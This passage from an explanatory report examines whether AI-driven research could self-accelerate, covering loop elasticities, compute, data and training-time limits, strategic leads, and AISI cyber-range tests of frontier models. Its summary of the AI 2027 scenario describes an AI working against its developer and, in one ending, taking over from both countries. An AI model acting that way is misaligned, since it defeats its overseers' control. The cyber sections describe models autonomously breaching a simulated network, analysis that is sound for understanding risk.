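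Other simplifications could make the loop look weaker than it is. An AI with better research taste than any human might find directions people would never have tried, but Tadepalli's model can represent this only as higher efficiency on an existing task. In the model, people also keep some tasks at every level of technology, so it cannot show what happens when a company no longer needs people.

### How strong the loop is now

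Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself at its present strength. They do not model individual tasks. In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three elasticities, or responses of one quantity to another, is above 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

| Elasticity | Current estimate | Basis |
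|---|---|---|
| Return to research: how much software efficiency rises with research effort | About 1 | Software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year |
| Response of research effort to capability | About 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A rough calculation from productivity surveys |
| Response of capability to software efficiency | About 7 ECI points for each tripling of efficiency | The relation between training compute and ECI scores |

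Cunningham and colleagues consider the last of these the best measured, although the estimate assumes that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in training compute. The return to research can also be estimated now, but only roughly, since no company publishes how it divides its research spending. The response of research effort to capability is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model.

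We can check the condition by following one round of the loop. If software efficiency triples, AI gains about 7 ECI points. With a return to research of 1, the next tripling comes just as quickly only if research effort has also tripled, so each ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. If each point adds only 9%, 7 points increase research effort 1.9-fold, and the next tripling takes longer. The strength of the loop, which is the product of the three elasticities, is then about 0.6.

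The 9% comes from comparing engineers' productivity at two points a little more than a year apart. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic engineers surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a different model from the one in the survey.

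Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Faster engineers also don't raise research effort fourfold unless experiment compute grows too. Both reasons suggest the loop is weaker than 0.6. But the gain per point may have increased recently, which the average would not show. If the whole gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

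They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon. In a separate note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say that no proposed bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it.

Hard-to-automate tasks can also limit the results of research. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, training still costs half as much as before. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at and progress then slows until AI can improve the rest.

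A weak software loop could still contribute to an acceleration if better AI brings in money for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the condition, so if software contributes 0.6, they would have to contribute another 0.4 to meet it. They would also work more slowly than the software loop.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues to calculate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, still expects very rapid AI progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

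Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate how research effort responds to capability, and it can produce the same range. It uses the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If a company spends efficiently and this share is 10%, then 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.1%. Existing estimates imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. Each point would then add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, a tenth to a fifth of what the loop needs. The 10% is illustrative, and other inputs could give the same range.

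The survey of Anthropic engineers can also lead to a low estimate. Suppose people account for a third of research spending, and AI makes them four times as productive without affecting anything else. Research effort then rises by about 3% for each ECI point, and the loop is about five times too weak.

This reasoning differs from Tadepalli's mainly in how much weight it gives AI. All three analyses are compatible with a return to research close to 1, so the difference need not come from how quickly ideas become harder to find. The low estimates use AI's present weight in research, which is small. Tadepalli's conditions describe a later stage, when AI does nearly all the tasks and its weight approaches 1. The loop could therefore be far too weak to sustain itself today and still become self-sustaining later.

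The spending method treats a better AI as more copies of the existing one, whereas in Tadepalli's model a better AI can also take over tasks that no number of copies could do before. This frees people to concentrate on the remaining tasks. The table applies Tadepalli's equations and main estimates to two imaginary companies that spend the same share of their labour budget on AI.

| | AI labour is scarce | Tasks that AI can do are scarce |
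|---|---|---|
| AI labour relative to human staff | 0.23 times | 10 times |
| Share of tasks AI can do | At least 19% | 50% |
| AI's share of spending on research labour | 19% | 19% |
| Research output relative to staff alone | 1.2 times | 4.3 times |
| Present strength of the loop | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The company with little AI labour has a loop as weak as Naam's. At the other company, people are the bottleneck, so every task they hand over to AI is valuable and progress accelerates for now. Spending data alone cannot show which of the two companies Anthropic or OpenAI more closely resembles. The total effect of AI on research output would be more informative, but the engineers' reported fourfold gain is too unreliable to settle the question. The 2.4 also depends on Tadepalli's r_C, which is uncertain, and holds only if experiment compute does not limit progress.

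*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other arguments, which do less to separate the two positions. One is that progress needs exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. But Tadepalli's model already includes ideas becoming harder to find, and it still allows an explosion if AI labour grows fast enough. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of an acceleration, but METR has since reported one inside Anthropic.

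Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. How much this matters depends on how long it remains true. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Patel reasons that AI research, like competitive programming, lets AI practise thousands of times and check its answers, and that AI has surpassed the best people in such fields within a few years. If so, the present strength of the loop is a poor guide to its strength a year or two from now.

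Patel's argument is most convincing for tasks with quick, cheap tests, such as making a program run faster. The value of a new model architecture may become clear only in a large and expensive training run, so AI gets far less practice at choosing one. If people keep making such choices for longer, their share of the work will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli's extrapolation from short, automatically scored tasks implies.

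## What could hold the loop back: compute, data and time

An AI that chose model architectures better than any person would still have to train models to find out whether its choices worked. That training needs chips, data and time, and any of the three could slow the loop even after AI has taken over every task that people now do.

### How labour and compute combine

Economists often describe two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research, let K be experiment compute and L research labour, both equal to 1 at today's level. Research effort is then:

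F = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then cannot rise above γ^(1/ρ) times today's level, however many AI researchers a company runs.

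*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates how high this ceiling might be. Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall. If labour and compute have equal weight, a σ of 0.7 limits software progress to six times today's pace. Estimates of σ from the wider economy imply limits from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

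Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while the loop would change it by orders of magnitude. They also account for more workers but not for smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, which brings σ closer to 1. Fast AI researchers might do this in weeks. After discussions with AI researchers, Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. Compute would then barely slow progress until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training grows 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

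The ceiling depends heavily on γ, which Forethought treats as a detail. With a σ of 0.83, the ceiling is 32 if compute has half the weight, but 8 if it has two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

### What company spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from AI companies themselves. They also worked out what must hold for progress to keep accelerating once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In terms of r, their conditions are:

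| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for continued acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r × (1−γ) is above 1 |
| σ below 1 | Ideas become easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Their method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher, and σ measures the size of that response. If salaries rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher rises by 25%, σ is about 2.5.

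The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, salaries from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had no series for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

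They then fitted two versions of the production function. In the first, the input is experiment compute itself, and σ comes out at 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest training runs:

number of frontier experiments = x × experiment compute / training compute

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller experiments, so if an experiment a thousandth the size of the final run is informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

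The two results come from the same history. The price of compute fell steeply relative to salaries while companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they chose to replace labour with compute. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier experiment rose faster than salaries, which suggests that companies paid more for experiments because they could not do without them.

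Neither estimate is strong. Both assume a constant ratio of one-third. If the true ratio is constant but different, σ is unaffected, because only changes over time affect it. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. This is a particular problem for the second, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The assumed ratio is also far from the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024, which implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

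Whitfill and Wu report that their findings hold up under several checks, but in one of these, calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, below the threshold. They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. The change is evidence against the first version, but it doesn't establish that the second is correct.

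### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The choice between the two versions depends on whether more efficient software lets a company run more informative experiments. If experiments on models of a given capability stay informative, doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many on the same chips. If experiments must resemble the latest model, efficiency gains don't help. For example, a company with ten times as much compute for experiments as for its final run can run 1,000 experiments at 1% of the final run's size. Better algorithms improve the experiments and the final model equally, so that number doesn't change.

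There is good evidence that small experiments can be useful. Chan and colleagues point to scaling laws, which researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict the performance of much larger ones. Forethought argues that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and work on improvements that need little training, such as better tools for existing models.

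The historical argument has a gap, because larger training runs may have produced some of the measured software progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the larger software gains at the scale of leading models come partly from the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Researchers limited to small runs could easily overlook such an innovation, since its advantage appears modest until it is tested in a large run. Scaling laws help only partly. They predict how a known method will improve with size, but a small error in the estimated slope for a new method can become a large error at the scale of leading models.

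Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express the difference in a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

An innovation that raises b adds the same capability at every budget, while one that raises k adds more as the budget grows. Their main estimate of software progress assumes that only b changes. To test this, they would need to compare gains at fixed budgets of very different sizes, which they leave to future work.

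Scale dependence would also weaken the loop directly. In a 2026 essay on data, Forethought accepts that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. It also accepts that r would then halve, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so halving them would put them all below 1.

### Experiments that could settle the question

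The random compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose would show how much today's researchers gain from extra chips. Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ in randomised trials, but σ also depends on how that gain changes when labour becomes abundant. A trial would therefore need to vary labour too, for instance by giving some teams many more AI agents, and to last long enough for the teams to reorganise their work.

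Ho and Whitfill also propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in large ones. If the best methods at small scale usually remain the best at large scale, experiment compute is a weaker constraint. Few organisations can run this test at the frontier, because it needs enough compute for a frontier training run.

AI companies could provide cheaper evidence from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide experiment compute among research areas and how that changes over time. A breakdown by experiment size would be especially useful. If experiments have grown in step with the companies' largest models, researchers probably need the larger experiments, although they may have run them simply because they could afford to.

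### Growth in the supply of chips

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed to isolate what software can do alone. This assumption is roughly accurate over a few months but not over two years. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, the stock would grow about elevenfold in that time.

More chips speed up research, but steady growth in chips does not make progress accelerate indefinitely. Suppose AI does all the research, r and σ are both 1, and experiment compute has two-thirds of the weight. After an initial jump, software efficiency doubles three times for every two doublings of the chip supply. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year, software efficiency grows sixfold a year, compared with threefold recently. If chips grow only 1.5-fold a year, it grows 1.8-fold, which is slower than today even with full automation.

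Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may constrain compute. A slowdown would also change the baseline for judging AI's contribution. If chips contributed 1.5-fold growth a year and software threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of tenfold, and capability scores would rise about two-thirds as fast. If AI then doubled the speed of software progress, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year. Capability scores would rise 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI's help, but only slightly faster than before the slowdown, so anyone looking only at the scores could miss a large contribution from AI.

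### Data

Language models have learned mainly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Progress does not strictly require more text, because better algorithms can learn more from the same data and researchers can reuse a dataset in any number of experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Forethought considers it plausible that much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as carefully filtered text and expert demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Once AI surpasses the experts, companies can no longer get better examples by hiring them. Estimates of r would then be too high, because they include gains from a source that runs out. Ho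 and Whitfill propose training old algorithms on new data, and new algorithms on old data, to help separate the effects of data and algorithms.

AI can produce some of the missing data itself. In mathematics and coding, models attempt problems, a program checks the answers, and the models learn from the successes. This can take them beyond human demonstrations because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. AI can also think for a long time about a problem and then train on the result. But producing data this way uses chips, so a shortage of data increases the demand for compute.

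A lack of training data on new methods could also slow AI research. Today's models can work with the transformer partly because people have written a vast number of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist at first, and current models need far more examples than people do. Under this "paradigm tax", as Forethought calls it, AI could match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on its own inventions until it had generated enough material or could learn from less.

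Forethought expects data problems to slow the loop but not to stop it from accelerating. For example, if one advance would have taken four months and the next would have taken one month, poor data that makes each take 50% longer would stretch them to six months and six weeks. The second would still be much faster. This argument assumes that the percentage slowdown stays about the same from one advance to the next. If each advance needs disproportionately more computing to create and check its training data, the acceleration could disappear. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

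Many ideas in AI research can be tested quickly, but Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. Ord (2026) similarly argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems excel in fields with no clear way to score an answer.

Forethought replies that AI researchers would invent learning algorithms that need as little data as people do. Such algorithms often transfer between fields. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaZero used the same method to master chess and Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. This is a plausible way to teach AI existing jobs, but recordings do not contain the results of experiments that nobody has done, so discoveries in biology would still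 have to wait for laboratory work.

### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. AI researchers might find improvements much faster than that and still have to wait for a new model that uses them.

A company can use efficiency gains to train an equally capable model faster instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. Without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the training time. The delay is therefore modest if acceleration is gradual, but if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the company needs two. The calculation assumes that the company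 can split training across its chips finely enough to finish in half the time.

The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought modelled this case with software progress starting at roughly ten times today's pace. The table shows the time until efficiency becomes infinite in Forethought's model, a stand-in for whatever real limit would come first.

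| Doublings of software efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Not all of the difference is waiting time. In the model, retraining also takes half of the compute that would otherwise go to research.

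Companies can avoid some retraining by repeatedly improving the same model, for example through fine-tuning or better tools. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord expects these quick improvements to run out if the underlying model stays the same.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once around the loop. It ranges from seconds for changing the software around a model, through months for training a new one, to decades for developing a new way to make chips. The equations for full automation don't include generation time, because improvement in them is continuous. Ord instead adds up the lengths of successive generations. Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many generations happen before then, so their lengths must shrink towards zero fast enough for the sum to be finite.

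A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord discusses, shows how much a minimum doubling time matters. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They can then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computers become infinitely fast after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, only five fit into those four years, and computers become 32 times faster.

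A minimum generation time rules out infinite capability but not acceleration, because each generation could bring a larger improvement than the last. Ord finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate while generations get shorter, continue at a fast but steady rate once they cannot get any shorter, and slow as capability nears its limit. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later reinforcement learning.

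These times largely determine how much a company could speed up progress. At the recent rate, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in three years. To achieve that growth in one year with a fixed stock of chips and a three-month generation time, a company would have to make each generation 5.6 times as efficient as the last. With a one-month generation time, a factor of 1.8 would be enough.

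## From faster research to strategic importance

Suppose a company overcame these limits and its AI progressed at ten times today's pace. Whether the balance of power changed would depend on how soon others caught up, and on what the company or its government could do with the new systems in the meantime.

A strategically important capability is decisive if rivals cannot counter it. An ability to disable a nuclear power's forces before it could retaliate would be decisive, while a cheap way to break into poorly defended computer networks would be important but not decisive. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He argued that the chance of one project getting such a lead depends on how far apart the leading projects are and how long the takeoff lasts. If the takeoff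 lasts weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the first project completes its takeoff before the rival's begins.

### How a short lead grows

Suppose one AI developer is three months ahead of another when it reaches a point at which AI makes its progress ten times as fast. The follower needs another three months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes 30 months of progress at today's rate, so its lead grows from three months of progress to 30.

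Cyber capability illustrates how much the length of a lead matters. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a developer three months ahead of a rival has AI that can handle tasks 1.6 times as long, and a 30-month lead raises that to about 80 times.

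The gap equals the progress the leader has made since it was where the follower is now:

gap in capability = lag in time × leader's average pace during the lag

Acceleration therefore makes a lead more valuable without making it longer in calendar time. A follower that takes the same path stays exactly three months behind.

However, followers do not have to take the same path. The table shows how far behind they would be, in months of progress at today's rate, if the leader keeps up its tenfold pace.

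| What the follower does | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's pace | 30 | 111 |
| Reaches the same point after 3 months and speeds up tenfold | 30 | 30 |
| Reaches the same point after 3 months but speeds up only fivefold | 30 | 75 |
| Copies the leader's method after 1 month and speeds up tenfold | 12 | 12 |
| Steals the leader's model after 1 month and speeds up tenfold | 0 | 0 |
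| Steals the leader's model after 1 month but speeds up only fivefold | 10 | 55 |

Stealing a model closes the gap immediately, but the gap stays closed only if the thief has enough chips to use the model as well as its owner does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese developer with a stolen American model could probably run fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments. But several American companies share the 72%, so the country's lead could be much safer than any one company's.

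The gap also closes if progress reaches a limit. If only 60 more months' worth of progress were possible, the leader would reach the limit after six months and the follower would catch up after nine. The leader could make its temporary advantage permanent only by using it to stop the follower, for example by sabotaging the follower's data centres or cutting off its supply of chips.

The example may overstate how much the gap would grow, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the leader jumps from today's pace to ten times that pace. If AI had already tripled both developers' pace, a three-month lag would already equal nine months of progress at today's pace, and the gap would grow from nine months to 30. Second, a tenfold pace is ambitious. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, ten years of progress in one year had a probability of only 18%.

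### What a leader could do with the gap

Chan and colleagues argue that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. How plausible this is depends on what the state would need besides better AI.

Further AI research is the application that requires the least beyond the AI system itself, because a company can immediately use a better system to help develop the next one. This matters because it widens the gap between the company and its competitors and brings every other capability closer, although by itself it changes nothing outside the company.

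Cyber operations come next because a state can run as many copies of an AI hacker as its chips allow and use them remotely, without building factories or asking the public to adopt anything.

Military research takes longer to have an effect. Suppose a new weapon needs two years of research and four years of testing and production. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the weapon takes 4.2 years instead of six. If a follower's AI produces the same design three months later and its factories are as good, it also fields the weapon three months later. The leader then has the weapon to itself for only three months, even though its AI lead is worth 30 months of progress at the original speed. The advantage would last longer if the follower had too few chips to speed up its own research, or if the leader could improve weapons it already had by updating their software.

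Chan and colleagues also worry that people with privileged or secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Leaders also have advisers and opponents who would argue back, but an AI that many officials consulted every day could influence a leader and their advisers at the same time.

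The last of these capabilities is administration. Anyone who wants to seize or hold power today needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, fewer people would have to agree. The relevant rivals are courts, legislatures and other parts of the same government, so the danger depends on whether those institutions have AI as good as the government's, not on a lead over foreign developers. Chan and colleagues expect this danger only in the longer run, because a state would first have to automate the work.

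Defence may also speed up less than attack. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

### The race in *AI 2027* and the motive to strike first

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, illustrates this reasoning. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. China has far fewer chips, so its government concentrates AI research in one national project and steals one of OpenBrain's models. The United States responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project. Officials in Washington fear that a few months' lead in AI could be enough to win a cyberwar or undermine nuclear deterrence, and they consider attacking Chinese data centres. The same events could also happen later than the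 scenario's dates.

Eventually OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress at 50 times the old rate, with China about two months behind. Two months at that pace equal about eight years at the old rate. OpenBrain then finds evidence that its AI is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on for fear of losing the race, and AI eventually takes over from both countries. In the other, it slows down to build a safer system, and the government preserves the American lead by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors.

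The choice is so hard because a developer that is three months ahead loses its whole lead if it stops for three months to fix a safety problem. If its rival reaches the tenfold pace during the pause, each further month of delay puts the developer another ten months of progress behind.

*AI 2027* shows that these motives are consistent with each other, but a scenario cannot show that governments would act on them. The officials in the scenario know roughly how fast AI is improving inside a private company and believe the trend will continue. Real officials might learn about an acceleration late, disbelieve it or disagree about what it means.

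A rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to act before that happens. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict. They cite a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any AI project that comes close to such a lead. The sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter states from racing ahead.

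Deterrence of this kind is less stable than it looks, because a state could easily misjudge either whether a rival's research is accelerating or whether to attack. Software progress leaves few signs outside the company, so the acceleration is hard to detect in time. The state must also decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking a country that may have nuclear weapons. A government could start a war over an intelligence explosion that was never going to happen, so belief in the lead argument can be dangerous even if the argument is false. Chan and colleagues want countries to make clear in advance whether and how they would deter a rival's expansion of automated AI research, and to agree on how to report early warnings.

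### What the hardest cyber test found

Researchers can best check the strategic claim in cyber, because they can build a realistic target and let an AI attack it. AISI does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed a second range that no model had solved.

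AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its defences, which include separate domains for office work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route for attackers to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its domains, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator account.

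AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

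The models' task was easier than a real attacker's in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help from them. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in through its outer systems. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' protections against password theft because it did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most organisations' networks, the simulated one was small, had no real users and used no cloud services.

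Most importantly, Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms. In 15 hours, a good team might notice strange traffic, disconnect the affected machines and change the passwords. An attacker would then have to stay hidden or recover after being discovered, and the range didn't test either ability. It showed that the models could find a way through strong but passive defences. However, AISI notes that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

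Tests on real software and hardware also found large gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite".

A decisive cyberattack would be harder still. The attacker would have to break into many different networks, stay undetected in all of them, disable them at the right moment and keep them from recovering. To prevent nuclear retaliation, it would also have to defeat systems cut off from the internet and people who can act without computers. Success on one network without defenders is weak evidence that an attacker could do all this.

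The results are more informative about speed. About seven months passed between AISI's report on The Last Ones and its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. At ten times the pace, the same advance would take about three weeks. In the five months AISI needed to build the range, AI would advance as much as it now does in more than four years. Defenders and testers already find it hard to keep up, and an acceleration would give them far less time.

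### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages. They can search their own systems before an attacker does, with full access to code and settings. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand in one month.

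If this continues, an attacker's lead in cyber capability should lose value quickly. An AI that is three months ahead can find flaws that nobody else knows about, but three months later the defenders' AI can find them too, and the attacker can exploit fewer of them as people install the fixes.

Installing security fixes is often the slow part. Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the view of an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender who lets an AI change a hospital's network risks breaking something that patients depend on, which an attacker doesn't have to worry about. Fixes can also help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the AI model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not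 yet delivered to the browser's users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

So far AI has increased the number of attacks more than it has changed their nature. In early November, officials had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. Lambert (2026) suggests in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the strain on emergency responders after a wave of serious disclosures in October is a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software.

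This record doesn't show that attackers have a decisive advantage, but it also gives little reason for confidence in the defence. Most of the attacks reported so far involved ordinary attackers using cheap, widely available models. A state with a secret model years ahead of these would be a more capable opponent, and it might not use its best methods until they mattered.

### Slow adoption and physical delays

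Narayanan and Kapoor would object to an earlier step in the argument. In their view, writers who infer more powerful states from more intelligent AI leave out most of what it takes to turn intelligence into power. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation as well as on intelligence. Factories that switched from steam to electricity gained little for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors. Better motors would not have removed the need for that redesign.

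The same would apply to a country whose AI suddenly became 30 months more advanced. Its army would have to decide which orders an AI may give, test it in conditions that resemble war, retrain its officers and change its supply systems. Mistakes could kill its own soldiers, so commanders would have good reason to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be most careful with uses where errors would do the most harm, and those uses would usually matter most to the balance of power.

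Physical experiments, supply chains and regulation would cause further delays, as Chan and colleagues accept. Some of these delays would shrink if AI could design better experiments or run robotic factories, but developing these would also take time.

The objection is strongest when both sides face the same delays. If two armies each need two years to adopt a new system and one's AI is only three months behind the other's, both can be ready at almost the same time. Even an enormous gap in AI capability could then make little difference on the battlefield. To gain more, the leader would have to adopt the technology much faster than its rival or use it within the three months.

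A government in an emergency might do that. Armies adopt technology faster in wartime, and an AI could help plan the change. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their 2025 essay, partly because so much of it is classified. Their evidence comes mainly from civilian technologies, where firms and customers can adopt them slowly. It is weakest for cyber operations and AI research, which need little adoption.

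### How far behind the followers are

A short lag between the leader and a rival makes it more likely that the rival can respond before the leader uses its advantage. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a public measure of how quickly capability spreads.

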